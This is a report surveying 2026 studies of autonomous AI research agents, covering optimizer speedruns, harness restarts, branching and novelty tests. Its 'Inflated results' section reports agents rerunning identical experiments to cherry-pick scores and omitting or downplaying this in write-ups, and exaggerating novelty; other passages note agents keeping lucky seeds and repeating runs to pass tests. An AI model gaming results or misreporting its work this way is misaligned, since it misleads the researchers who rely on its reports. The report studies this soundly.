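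Its best version lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error calculated from the loss, by about 5% compared with Muon. About 3% came from normalizing the momentum before the Newton–Schulz rounds, which is also the central idea of MuonEq. Another 2% came from weight decay, a standard technique for keeping weights small. The agent's starting code had left it out, so adding it was a correction like the ones Karpathy's agent made. The agent also found a version that needed no extra memory and lowered perplexity by 4.8%.

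Zimmer and colleagues could not guarantee that the combination was new. The agent had found several papers on normalizing Muon's updates, including the one on NorMuon. The researchers also tested the result on only one type of model and one dataset. Even so, the case makes it harder to say that an agent couldn't come up with ideas like MuonEq. A person had chosen a promising question and given the agent good starting code, which may have been all the help it needed.

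### Eighteen models without the internet

In May, the agents may have lacked new ideas because they concentrated too much on other people's proposals. Prime Intellect therefore cut off internet access for a larger study in August 2026, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. It ran 18 models a total of 153 times, with eight H200 processors for each run. The agents got the training code and the rules, and knew that a better method existed but not what it was.

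The agents started from a tuned program that needed 3,290 steps under the study's own test, though the contest had accepted it at 3,250. To claim an improvement, an agent had to train the model eight times from fixed random seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859. A program whose true average loss was 3.28 would pass by luck only about once in a thousand attempts. Fixing the number of runs prevented agents from repeating runs until they passed the statistical test, as some had done in earlier experiments.

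The best result humans had claimed at the time was 2,600 steps, which the contest had not yet accepted. Fable 5 did best of the 18 models. Its 2,726 steps closed 82% of the gap between the starting program and the human result. Opus 5 reached 2,920, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached 2,930.

Fable 5's result shows how much the newer models had improved. It beat the May record by about 200 steps without seeing anyone's proposals, and its run used about 1,700 processor-hours, compared with 14,000 for the two agents in May. GPT-5.5, which took part in both studies, got only to 3,234 steps in August, compared with 2,950 in May, when it could read people's methods. But its August run lasted only 1.1 days, so the lack of human ideas can't explain the whole difference.

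Even without internet access, the models could still use what they had learned about optimizers in training. Prime Intellect noted that the models' training data ended at different dates, so some may have been trained on papers that others weren't. It found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs. The changes that worked all resembled existing ones, such as limiting the size of updates, averaging the weights near the end of training, and keeping the learning rate high for longer.

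### How sharply progress slowed

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives each model's record after 24 hours and at the end of its best run, so we can compare progress on the first day with progress afterward.

| Model | Steps cut on day one | Steps cut later | Later days | Later steps cut per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 280 | 284 | 7.7 | 37 |
| Opus 5 | 245 | 125 | 1.9 | 66 |
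| Kimi K3 (best run) | 165 | 195 | 2.6 | 75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 118 | 5.1 | 23 |
| Opus 4.8 | 110 | 162 | 2.0 | 81 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 65 | 105 | 0.9 | 117 |

Of the 13 listed runs that lasted at least 1.8 days, all but Qwen3.8 Max's slowed after the first day. From then on, Fable 5 averaged about an eighth of its first-day pace and GPT-5.6 Sol less than a fifth. The averages after the first day aren't directly comparable between models, because longer runs include more of the slow period.

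Fable 5's gains slowed after the first day, as the apple-picking model predicts, but its later days together brought slightly more improvement than the first. The first day cut 280 steps from 3,290 (8.5%). The later days cut another 284 from the remaining 3,010 (9.4%), so stopping the run after a day would have missed about half of the total reduction.

Two different curves fit Fable 5's figures. The simplest apple-picking curve fits if the improvements left within the agent's reach halved each day. Fable 5 would then have had about 19 steps left to find after five days and fewer than two at the end of its run. The figures also fit a curve in which each doubling of the agent's time brought the same gain, about 91 steps. Equal gains per doubling are close to what METR saw with newer models in the wall-clock contest.

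Letting Fable 5 run for another 8.7 days would distinguish the two curves. The apple-picking curve predicts a gain of fewer than two more steps, while steady gains per doubling would give about 91. Prime Intellect mentions that a single late discovery was worth 31 steps, which hints at steady gains per doubling. If that discovery came after the fifth day, it was worth more than all the gains remaining under the apple-picking curve.

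The way the company chose its runs exaggerates the slowdown somewhat. It usually started at least three runs of each model, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising. Runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart at that point. With that much variation, the best of three would be about 40 steps ahead of the average by luck, and we wouldn't expect the luck to continue. This makes little difference to Fable 5, whose pace fell from 280 steps a day to 37. But subtracting 40 steps from Opus 4.8's first-day cut leaves 70, compared with 81 a day afterwards, so it may not have slowed at all.

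### What separated strong models from weak ones

Most of the models found similar ideas, and the successful ones didn't simply run more experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol ran 963 experiments and cut 248 steps, while Opus 5 ran 292 and cut 370. Prime Intellect attributes the difference in results to which experiments the models chose, how carefully they carried them out and how they interpreted noisy results.

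Noise is a serious problem on this track because most improvements are small. The company's threshold implies that the final loss varies by about 0.0013 (one standard deviation) between runs with different seeds. An agent that trained an old and a new program once each would need a difference of about 0.0036 to be reasonably sure it wasn't noise, which is more than twice the margin an agent had to beat to claim a record.

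The instructions gave the agents a noise estimate that was slightly too large, whether deliberately or not. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were mostly near the top of the results. In 42, the agent also discovered that the loss varies a little even when the seed stays the same, because the processors don't always perform calculations in the same order. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knew this could test two programs on the same seed and detect differences that would otherwise have taken many more training runs to find.

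Weaker models often gave up on an approach after one bad result. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned row normalization, the idea behind MuonEq, because of errors in its own code. Kimi K3 was more careful with SOAP, another optimizer, which had produced a very high loss of 4.79. It built a small test problem, found the fault and brought the loss down to 3.57, but Muon was at 3.31, and the agent dropped SOAP. Opus 4.7's record program in May had used SOAP successfully on some layers, so Kimi K3 had probably ruled out only one way of using it.

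The best models kept returning to old results. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting it had already tested under an earlier version of the program. Kimi K3 removed two components that had helped it set its previous record, because a new kind of normalization had made them useless. When Fable 5 could no longer find gains from single changes, it began testing pairs of changes that made the program worse individually but helped in combination. Its late 31-step gain came from returning to an idea it had tried before.

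These results fit Cunningham and Shetty's hilly landscape, where improvements depend on one another, better than the simple apple-picking model, where an agent has no reason to recheck the lower branches. Fifty possible changes make 1,225 pairs. At about 93 experiments a day, Fable 5 would have needed about 13 days to test every pair once. An agent with good judgement about which pairs to try could therefore keep finding improvements for a long time, though probably more slowly than at first.

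Kimi K3 found new Newton–Schulz coefficients that brought the strengths almost exactly to 1, whereas the usual ones left them between 0.68 and 1.13. Training with the more accurate version gave a slightly worse loss, 3.2890 instead of 3.2868. Noise could explain a difference this small, but the agent had good reason not to assume that a more accurate method would train better.

### A limit of the contest or of the models?

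The models seemed to understand optimizers in depth, so Prime Intellect was surprised by how few new ideas they had. It could not tell whether the contest had caused this or the models were incapable of more.

The contest rewards caution. An agent can nearly always expect some gain from tuning what it has, while a new optimizer will probably do worse until the agent has retuned everything around it. Even an inventive agent might sensibly stick to known methods for a week. The agents became slightly more creative when they had no access to papers, which suggests that their creativity depended partly on their surroundings.

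On the other hand, people produced new ideas for the same contest under the same scoring. Contra-Muon appeared during the two weeks of the May study, while two agents with 14,000 processor-hours produced nothing comparable. But the human ideas came from a community of researchers, and nobody recorded how many hours they spent or how many of their ideas failed. Repeating the novelty check with Fable 5 or a newer model would be a better test, particularly if some human experts worked under the same conditions.

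Differences between individual models should also be treated with caution. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps with the company's own harness and 2,974 with Moonshot's, but that 44-step gap is no larger than the usual difference between two runs of the same model. The runs also lasted from 0.6 to 8.7 days, and several were still going when the company published its table. The company is more confident about the broad tiers, since Fable 5 and Opus 5 came out ahead whether it allowed the models equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of written output.

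These results come from training a very small model. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from such a contest would work for training large models, although Muon did. The AI models it compared are no longer the newest. METR tested Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 in September, but on a version of the wall-clock contest, so those tests don't show whether a newer model would find new optimizers or just get closer to 2,600 steps with the same methods.

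## Why long autonomous runs stop finding new ideas

In the apple-picking model, an agent stalls because it has found everything within its reach, and only a more capable agent can go further. But an agent can also stall because it searches badly, for example by refining its first decent idea for days or giving up while good ideas remain. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by keeping the language model the same and changing only its harness. If progress resumes, the missing improvements were within the model's ability.

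### Ten weeks on one neural network

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent run a research project for about ten weeks. The agent had to design an image classifier without spatial attention, the mechanism that most such networks use to compare different parts of an image. Published recipes mostly assume it, so the agent couldn't simply copy one. As in Karpathy's autoresearch, the agent tested one change at a time and kept a change only if it raised accuracy.

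The first 42 changes raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, from 69.67% to 95.10%. Progress went through three stages:

| Stage | Changes tried | Changes kept | Average gain per kept change | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 6 | 4 | 5.71 points | 22.85 points |
| Tuning | 7 | 5 | 0.32 points | 1.59 points |
| Saturation | 29 | 6 | 0.17 points | 0.99 points |

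The first change, which added a standard type of layer, brought a gain of 21.41 points. In the last stage, the agent still had plenty of plausible ideas, but few of them helped, and it didn't recognise that it needed a different kind of idea.

The researchers ended the saturation by changing the agent's working conditions. They gave it access to papers and code repositories, told it that it could change the network's code as well as its settings, and required it to cite a source for each proposal or label the proposal a guess. The agent altered the code in 16 of the next 21 changes it tried, compared with only two of the first 42. Those 21 changes added 1.49 points. The average gain per change was about twice that during the saturation, although fewer errors remained to fix.

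The same model therefore got past its plateau, but the three new conditions were introduced together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Part of the original plateau may have come from instructions that steered the agent towards adjusting settings. The agent also chose the new mechanisms from the literature and adapted them rather than inventing its own, much as the agents in the optimizer speedrun chose and adapted other contestants' proposals.

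Safdar and Saadeldin blame the keep-or-revert rule for most of the agent's caution. Under that rule, the agent keeps a change only if it improves the current best design, so it can't return to an earlier design or combine two changes that each fail alone. But some of the caution seemed to come from the model. After a bold idea failed, the agent made only small proposals for several turns, even when it was free to try another bold one.

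The same thing happened near the end of the project, on the much larger ImageNet collection, where the agent kept two of 18 changes and gained 0.26 points. It wrote in its notes to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", and then proposed another variation on the same design. This was a single run, and no human worked on the same problem, so a person might have stalled too.

Moving to a new problem also gave the agent more to tune. On CIFAR-10, it had gained 0.68 points by switching off two techniques that blend training images. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories, it gained 0.77 points by switching one of them back on. Changing the problem can therefore make easy gains available again, which the apple-picking model doesn't allow for because its tree is fixed.

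### How strategies narrow to tuning

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same narrowing on a wide range of scientific problems in *Automating ML for Science*. They gave agents 20 published benchmarks from 11 fields, including dark-matter detection and RNA design. Each agent started from the best published model and had 12 hours and eight processors to improve it. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 10.4% on average, and GPT-5.4, running in Codex, gained 4.4%.

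The agents began with varied ideas but soon turned to adjusting settings and combining models. An agent that found a helpful component in the first hour often spent the rest of the run tuning around it. Agents also mistook standard techniques for new ones, which gave them little reason to look further. Claude Code, for example, repeatedly presented the cosine learning-rate schedule as a creative breakthrough, though it is a common way of lowering the learning rate during training.

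Codex hardly searched in the usual sense. Within the first hour of a 12-hour run, it typically wrote one long script of experiments, then waited for it to finish without analysing any results along the way. It was active for only about one hour in total, so a low score from such a run is weak evidence of what the model could have found.

*Beneath the Diff* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the loop. An agent that keeps whatever improves the score will increasingly favour the few kinds of edit that reliably improve it, even when the underlying system is no better. For example, Karpathy's agent kept random seeds that scored well by luck.

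To counter these habits, Zhong and colleagues wrote three short instruction files. In the first, they told the agent to read widely in the scientific field and machine learning, and to play a "crazy research scientist" who despises tuning. The second covered how to keep the processors busy. The third interrupted the agent every hour with the question of whether it was designing creative experiments or just tweaking settings. With the same models, the average gain rose to 20.1% for Opus and 8.1% for Codex.

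The best result was on a benchmark about power flow in electricity grids. Opus used the fact that the error measure follows from Kirchhoff's circuit laws to train the network directly on that measure, without labelled answers. It then used the network's prediction as a starting point for solving the physical equations. Its improvement rose from 64.4% to 91.0%.

Six of the 20 benchmarks accounted for about three-quarters of Opus's extra gain, and the median benchmark rose by only about five percentage points. Most gains still came from engineering. The files also helped agents run more experiments in the same 12 hours, so part of the improvement may come from a higher r_A (the agent's speed of search) rather than a higher λ.

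Making an agent search for longer doesn't always lead to a better result. The agent in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) tended to write its report after one shallow pass. The researchers first added a paragraph to its instructions encouraging it to borrow mechanisms from other fields. The agent began combining mechanisms earlier, but it still stopped after one pass, and the best result didn't change. They then built an external program that could prevent the agent from stopping. This made the agent search more, but in one run it still kept the baseline it started with.

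### Moving agents between groups of ideas

A plateau doesn't necessarily mark the limit of what a model can find, because copies of the same agent can level off at different scores. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Fork-and-Flush* by running the same agent eight times on each of 13 problems, such as packing shapes, scheduling jobs and breaking codes. On one programming-contest puzzle, the final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and spending a lot more didn't close the gap.

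To see whether the runs were exploring different ideas, the researchers drew a map of the agents' solutions:

1. They took up to 51 evenly spaced submissions from each run.
2. A language model rewrote each one as a description of its method, so that two programs wouldn't count as similar just because they shared a coding style.
3. The language model compared the descriptions in threes and judged which pairs were most alike.
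4. A program placed the submissions on a flat map so that the distances agreed with as many of these judgements as possible.

The researchers held back a fifth of the judgements to test the maps. Across five problems, the maps predicted 85% of those judgements correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and 56% for a rule based only on which run each submission came from.

Most runs stayed in one region of the map, which the researchers call an idea basin. On the contest puzzle, the eight runs settled into five basins and mostly stayed there, refining what they had. The evidence is limited because one language model produced both the descriptions and the judgements. On job scheduling, the regions overlapped too much for the researchers to draw conclusions from them.

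Their remedy, fork-and-flush, starts four agents from scratch and gives each about 6% of the total budget. The agent with the best score becomes the leader and continues alone. When the run has used a third of its budget, the method makes four copies of the leader's files and gives each copy to an agent with an empty conversation. These agents can see the work so far but not the reasoning behind it. Each uses another 6% of the budget, and the best one becomes the new leader. The process repeats when the run has used two-thirds of its budget.

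Fork-and-flush spends much of its budget on branches it later abandons. About 72% of the money goes to the three rounds of four agents, and only about 46% of the total goes to the line of work that leads to the final answer. Even so, fork-and-flush had the best average result on 12 of the 13 problems. On a scale where 0 is the worst run on a problem and 1 is the best, it averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for a single long run and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs, each with a quarter of the budget.

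The researchers also tested each half of the method on 11 of the problems:

| Method, with equal budgets | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single run | 0.45 |
| Empty the conversation but don't branch | 0.55 |
| Branch but keep the conversation | 0.57 |
| Do both | 0.71 |

In one run of the method on the shape-packing problem, for example, the leader stalled and three of the four new agents stayed close to its solution. The fourth jumped to another basin in its first submission, moving 43 times as far across the map as a typical step. On a map drawn a second way, the jump was only ten times as long as a typical step, but still more than twice the longest step in any single run. The run finished at 93.9, while the median single run reached 84.6.

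Three of the four agents came up with nothing new, so clearing the conversation doesn't reliably produce a new idea. It gives the method several chances to find one, and the method keeps whichever attempt scores best. Telling agents to be original made no measurable difference. Half of the new agents in each round were explicitly told to choose a different approach, and they won 81 of 178 rounds, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

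The plateaus were also hard to detect. An earlier version of the method branched only when progress stalled, but 15 of 25 runs used up their budgets without ever branching, partly because tiny improvements kept resetting the stall detection. An agent can therefore look productive for days while only refining the same basic approach.

Code-breaking was the exception among the 13 problems. A single run solved an average of 155 of 200 cases, compared with 145 for fork-and-flush and 141 for four short separate runs. This problem probably benefits from one long, uninterrupted effort.

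Fork-and-flush's advantage over repeated single runs depended on the problem. On the contest puzzle, the best single run did at least as well as the best fork-and-flush run, so repeating single runs would eventually have been enough. But on a problem about putting 1,000 items in the best order, fork-and-flush averaged 49.5, far above the 30.3 scored by the best single run in the comparison.

### Starting again from the best solution

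*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) goes further and discards the files too. A new agent receives only the best solution so far, its score and the original instructions. The paper argues that the best solution already contains most of what worked, while the record of failed attempts mainly makes the next agent too cautious.

The researchers have good evidence that the agents are timid. One task was to write a kernel for a simulated processor that would finish in as few clock cycles as possible. Over three long runs, single agents produced nothing new in 532 of 763 turns, which used about two-thirds of the money. In nearly all of these turns, the agent looked at one file at most and announced that it had reached a plateau. One agent called 1,710 cycles "the practical limit" but later reached 1,644. The researchers' best team of agents, using the same model,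 reached 1,077.

In another session, the agent had a promising idea but rejected it because of a mistaken calculation. It later corrected the mistake and worked out more of the details, then decided the change was too complex and risky to try. The agent found this idea but never tested it, so it would be misleading to count the idea as beyond the agent's reach.

The full method uses a team of four agents that can read one another's solutions. The team restarts from its best solution three times during a run. The table shows averages over three runs, with the same model and total spending in every column.

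| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team that restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle puzzle (thousands of points, higher is better) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Kernel (clock cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Sliding puzzle (points, higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Karpathy's autoresearch (validation loss, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

On Karpathy's task, four separate agents did no better than one, as the apple-picking model predicts. The team that restarted then did better than both, using the same AI model.

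That comparison mixes the effects of restarting and teamwork. To separate them, the researchers gave every agent 30 more attempts in runs of the rectangle puzzle that had stalled. Some agents continued with their full history, while others started fresh from the best solution.

| Setup | Gain from continuing | Cost | Gain from restarting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | $6.66 | 4.5% | $3.44 |
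| Four separate agents | 1.9% | $27.51 | 7.0% | $13.97 |
| Team of four | 1.4% | $24.67 | 9.2% | $15.32 |

Restarting was cheaper because the model no longer had to reread a long history at every turn. In the first ten attempts, the fresh agents typically changed 40 lines of code at a time, compared with six for those that continued, and wrote about three times as much reasoning. The result comes from one puzzle with three runs per setup, and the team's gain varied widely between runs.

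Teamwork seems to help agents keep working on a bold idea after it first fails. In one kernel run, the team had stalled at 1,201 cycles. After a restart, one agent tried a much larger change, which at first slowed the kernel to 1,409 cycles. A second version only matched the starting point. The agent then borrowed a small trick from a teammate's code and reached 1,136 cycles. Under a strict keep-or-revert rule, it would have discarded the change after the first attempt.

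Restarting doesn't remove the plateau permanently. The agents' edits shrank again within each round, and on all four tasks the third restart helped less than the first. On the rectangle puzzle, the three restarts added about 104,000, 50,000 and 18,000 points. If every later restart added half as many points as the one before, together they would add only another 18,000, or less than 2%.

Tan and colleagues think progress slowed because the solutions were approaching the best possible. But the curve would look the same if the agent were running out of ideas it could find. The researchers would need a known optimum, or results from people who kept working on the same solutions, to tell which was happening.

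### An agent that redesigns its own harness

If the harness matters this much, an agent could try to improve it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with AIDE², a system from Weco AI, a company that builds research agents. In AIDE², a research agent tries to improve programs for a set of machine-learning and optimization tasks. A second agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps a new version only if it scores higher on data that the research agent can't see.

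Every version used Gemini 3 Flash and had the same budget per task, including the cost of running its programs, so none could score higher just by spending more. In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749.

The researchers then tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites. Higher scores are better on all four.

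| Benchmark | Starting agent | After 47 rewrites | After 85 rewrites | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

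The final agent clearly beat the human-built one on programming contests and weather forecasting, though the weather benchmark was a single task. The two were about equal on research code. The improvement doesn't seem to come from exploiting weak tests. On a separate set of kernel tasks, the share of kernels that looked fast in isolation but not in real training fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent.

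The redesign added remedies much like those in the other two studies. Every five steps, the agent takes its best solution and develops it using a different strategy, such as a conservative change or an aggressive rewrite. It also gives the model a short summary of recent attempts, whereas the original agent gave it the entire history. By the end of a run, this made prompts seven to about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark.

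These are known techniques, and the method for choosing between strategies dates from 2002. The starting agent was a stripped-down version of an older Weco product, and the human-built agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, proposed all the rewrites. The experiment therefore shows AI doing competent engineering on a harness, building on a lot of human work.

The self-improvement also seemed to be levelling off. The rewrites after the 47th helped on programming contests but made little difference on the other three benchmarks. The researchers also tried using the version from step 47, instead of the human-built agent, to propose rewrites. The average final scores for the two setups were 0.780 and 0.782. Three runs of each were too few to detect a modest difference, but the comparison gives no evidence that a better research agent is also better at improving research agents.

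### Does λ belong to the model or the harness?

Cunningham and Shetty partly anticipate these results. They write that agents stop making progress and then need "either stronger models or better harnesses", so their λ depends on more than the language model. But the harness matters more than that remark suggests. With $20 per task on ALE-Bench, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the redesigned harness, while the much stronger Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the original one. Comparing the models by these scores would wrongly rank Gemini 3 Flash's reach above Fable 5's.

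Reach does not explain all of this. Shorter prompts also let an agent take more steps for the same money, which raises r_A in the model but does not change λ. A comparison at equal cost can separate the effect of extra steps from that of reach only if the original agent had already stopped improving. Fork-and-flush nearly meets this condition, because the researchers set each budget at about the point where single runs levelled off. The restarts on the rectangle puzzle meet it more directly, since those agents had stalled and gained little from further attempts.

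A fresh copy of the same model took over where the first had stalled and gained 4.5%, nearly three times as much as the first copy gained by continuing. This contradicts the prediction that a second run of the same agent adds almost nothing. But the team's later restarts on the same puzzle added less and less, which supports a weaker version of the prediction.

The results on Karpathy's task, a close relative of the speedrun, suggest that a harness with restarts might raise the largest speedup METR's speedrun agents could find, though METR doubted that a better harness would. METR's figures may therefore understate what the same models could have done. The results also mean that a laboratory could get one of the apple-picking model's jumps in progress by changing a few hundred lines of harness code, without waiting for a new AI model.

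No one has shown that a better harness produces deeper ideas, though. The run in the fork-and-flush study reached basins it hadn't explored before, but nobody checked whether they were new to the field. The architecture agent got past its plateau by using mechanisms that were already published. These remedies may mostly help agents use more of the knowledge already in their models.

The language model still limits how much a better harness can help. On MLE-Bench, the redesigned harness made no measurable difference to Fable 5. Cai and colleagues also ran three small language models on a logic puzzle, MAX-3-SAT, and varied its difficulty by changing the number of variables from 10 to 100,000. Repeated runs differed most when a model did about half as well as a strong conventional solver. The runs all succeeded on easy puzzles and all failed in much the same way on very hard ones. Branching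 and restarting work by choosing the best of several different attempts, so they help most with problems at the edge of a model's ability and hardly at all with those far beyond it.

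## Tests of whether agents can invent a new method

Restarts and branching help agents use more of the knowledge already in their models, which is different from coming up with something new. Contests with a running score are a poor test of invention, because tuning usually raises the score more than inventing does. The optimizer speedrun included one direct test, in which two agents had to pass a novelty check, and neither made any improvement. Other researchers have since asked agents for new methods and compared the results with human work.

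### A method hidden from the models

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one that people recently published. Epoch AI chose a paper from January 2026 that the models had never seen, and cut the agents off from the internet so they couldn't look it up.

The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method for post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that merely continues text into one that follows instructions and solves problems. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program marks the answer right or wrong, and training makes right answers more likely. But a single mark gives the model little information about where a long answer went wrong. SDPO gets more out of each attempt:

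1. The model attempts a problem and receives feedback, such as the error message from a program that crashed.
2. The same model looks at its attempt again with the feedback in view, and recalculates how likely it would now be to write each word.
3. Training moves the model's original predictions towards these better-informed ones, so the words that led to the error become less likely.

SDPO trains the model without the feedback to imitate the same model with the feedback, so it doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher. Researchers call this imitation "distillation" and had used it for years before SDPO.

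The agents could succeed by rediscovering SDPO or by finding another method that was new to them and beat a strong existing baseline by as much as SDPO did. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and had to do the whole job, from thinking of ideas to deciding when to stop.

Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the gain that came from the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even this seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method made no real improvement, and Owen's full report (2026), which has the same title, gives its share of the gain as 2%.

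### Inflated results

Both agents' write-ups made the results look better than this. When the agents struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the scores that came out well. The best of ten identical runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if the method does nothing. According to their logs, both agents recognised the problem and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, while Sol left them out.

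The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described in detail mechanisms that had contributed little, and barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the agents' reasoning showed that the agents had built on it. Owen and Bye aren't sure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

The apple-picking equations include the resources needed to run an agent but not the work of checking whether each discovery is real. For a faster training program, checking takes little work because anyone can rerun the code. For a supposedly new method, a person has to separate the effect of the idea from the effects of luck and tuning, then read enough of the literature to know whether the idea is new.

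### Models that already knew the answer

While Epoch AI was finishing the study, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Both had more recent training data and showed signs of having memorized details of the SDPO paper. Epoch AI tested them anyway, and in a separate experiment gave Fable 5 the text of the paper.

| Agent | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
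| Fable 5 | None | 2% of SDPO's gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorized | Highest score of the agents, from a partial copy of SDPO |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably memorized | Tried SDPO, then dropped it after several failed experiments |
| Fable 5 with the paper | Full text | Still below the original result |

Astra didn't mention SDPO in its account of the method, but it had searched the starting code for that name while working. Owen and Bye therefore attribute most of Astra's score to memory. Its higher score doesn't show whether Astra is more inventive than Sol.

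The last three agents had the idea, or most of it, and still couldn't reproduce the gain, so Sol and Fable 5 might have fallen short even if they had thought of something as good as SDPO. An agent must both find an improvement and make it work, and InnovationEval measures these two abilities together, although a lack of each would need a different remedy. If agents lacked only ideas, a laboratory could supply them and leave the rest to the agents. Fable 5.1's attempt suggests that this wouldn't always be enough, because a new method often fails at first and the agent has to judge whether the idea or its own implementation is at fault.

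### Two unpublished research questions

A published method is no longer hidden once a new model trains on it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using two papers that weren't public yet, both submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One concerned personas and the other TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data. An agent received each paper's central question, and the original authors reviewed what it wrote as if it were a conference submission. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation.

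The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate compute credits, and full web access. It did all the engineering without human help, but both sets of authors firmly rejected the result.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
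| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The reviewers objected less to a lack of originality than to the choice of data and experiments, which they considered unprincipled, and to conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. Most of the work built on earlier research, but they found new datasets and a few new methods of interest.

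The agents' early ideas were better than their papers. They proposed directions much like those the original authors had taken, then ruled them out after testing them on small handmade or synthetic datasets. These tests were too weak to show anything, but the agents reported the failures as findings. Although the agents had thought of these directions, they would count as beyond the agents' reach in an apple-picking model because the agents never got anything from them.

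Both agents also dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, about 7% of the time they had, and neither changed its approach fundamentally afterwards. Other researchers have seen similar narrowing in long runs, but these agents had plenty of warning. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. Both finished with hours to spare and more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

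Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and nearly all the same failures appeared. That makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused them. But the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approach they had spent months on. The researchers released the material for one of the papers so that other experts could judge it.

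Other AI systems have had papers accepted under blind review. In 2025, one of three papers by Sakana's AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. Intology's system Zochi had a paper accepted that year at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, though people helped prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues give these results little weight because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Still, the acceptances are a reason not to conclude from two rejections that agents can never produce publishable research.

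### Three novel solutions out of 252

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study with easier tasks. It gave seven models 36 tasks in model development, system optimization, puzzles and low-level programming for graphics processors. Each model made three attempts at each task, and each attempt lasted between two and 12 hours. Language models then judged whether the best of the three attempts used a new approach. Only three of the 252 solutions judged did, or 1.2%. Nearly all the rest adapted or combined established techniques.

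The agents were good at most other things. On a scale from 0 to 1, the seven models scored between 0.88 and 0.97 for how reliably they turned their proposals into working code. They scored only 0.47 to 0.61 for how quickly their chosen directions led to a strong solution. The strongest model, Opus 4.7, covered about three-quarters of the distance between the starting program and an expert's solution.

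The three novel solutions are harder to interpret as evidence about invention. The tasks came from AutoLab, an existing collection in which every starting program is deliberately worse than it needs to be. Known techniques were therefore enough for large gains, and the agents had no particular reason to try anything else. The count also includes only the highest-scoring of each agent's three attempts at a task, so it would leave out a new idea that scored slightly lower than a standard method the agent used in another attempt.

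Another weakness is that the judges could be wrong. If they mistook 1% of ordinary solutions for novel ones, they would count two or three novel solutions out of 252 even if there were none. If they missed half of the novel solutions, the true number would be six. Novelty would still be rare in either case, but small differences between models or tasks would be meaningless.

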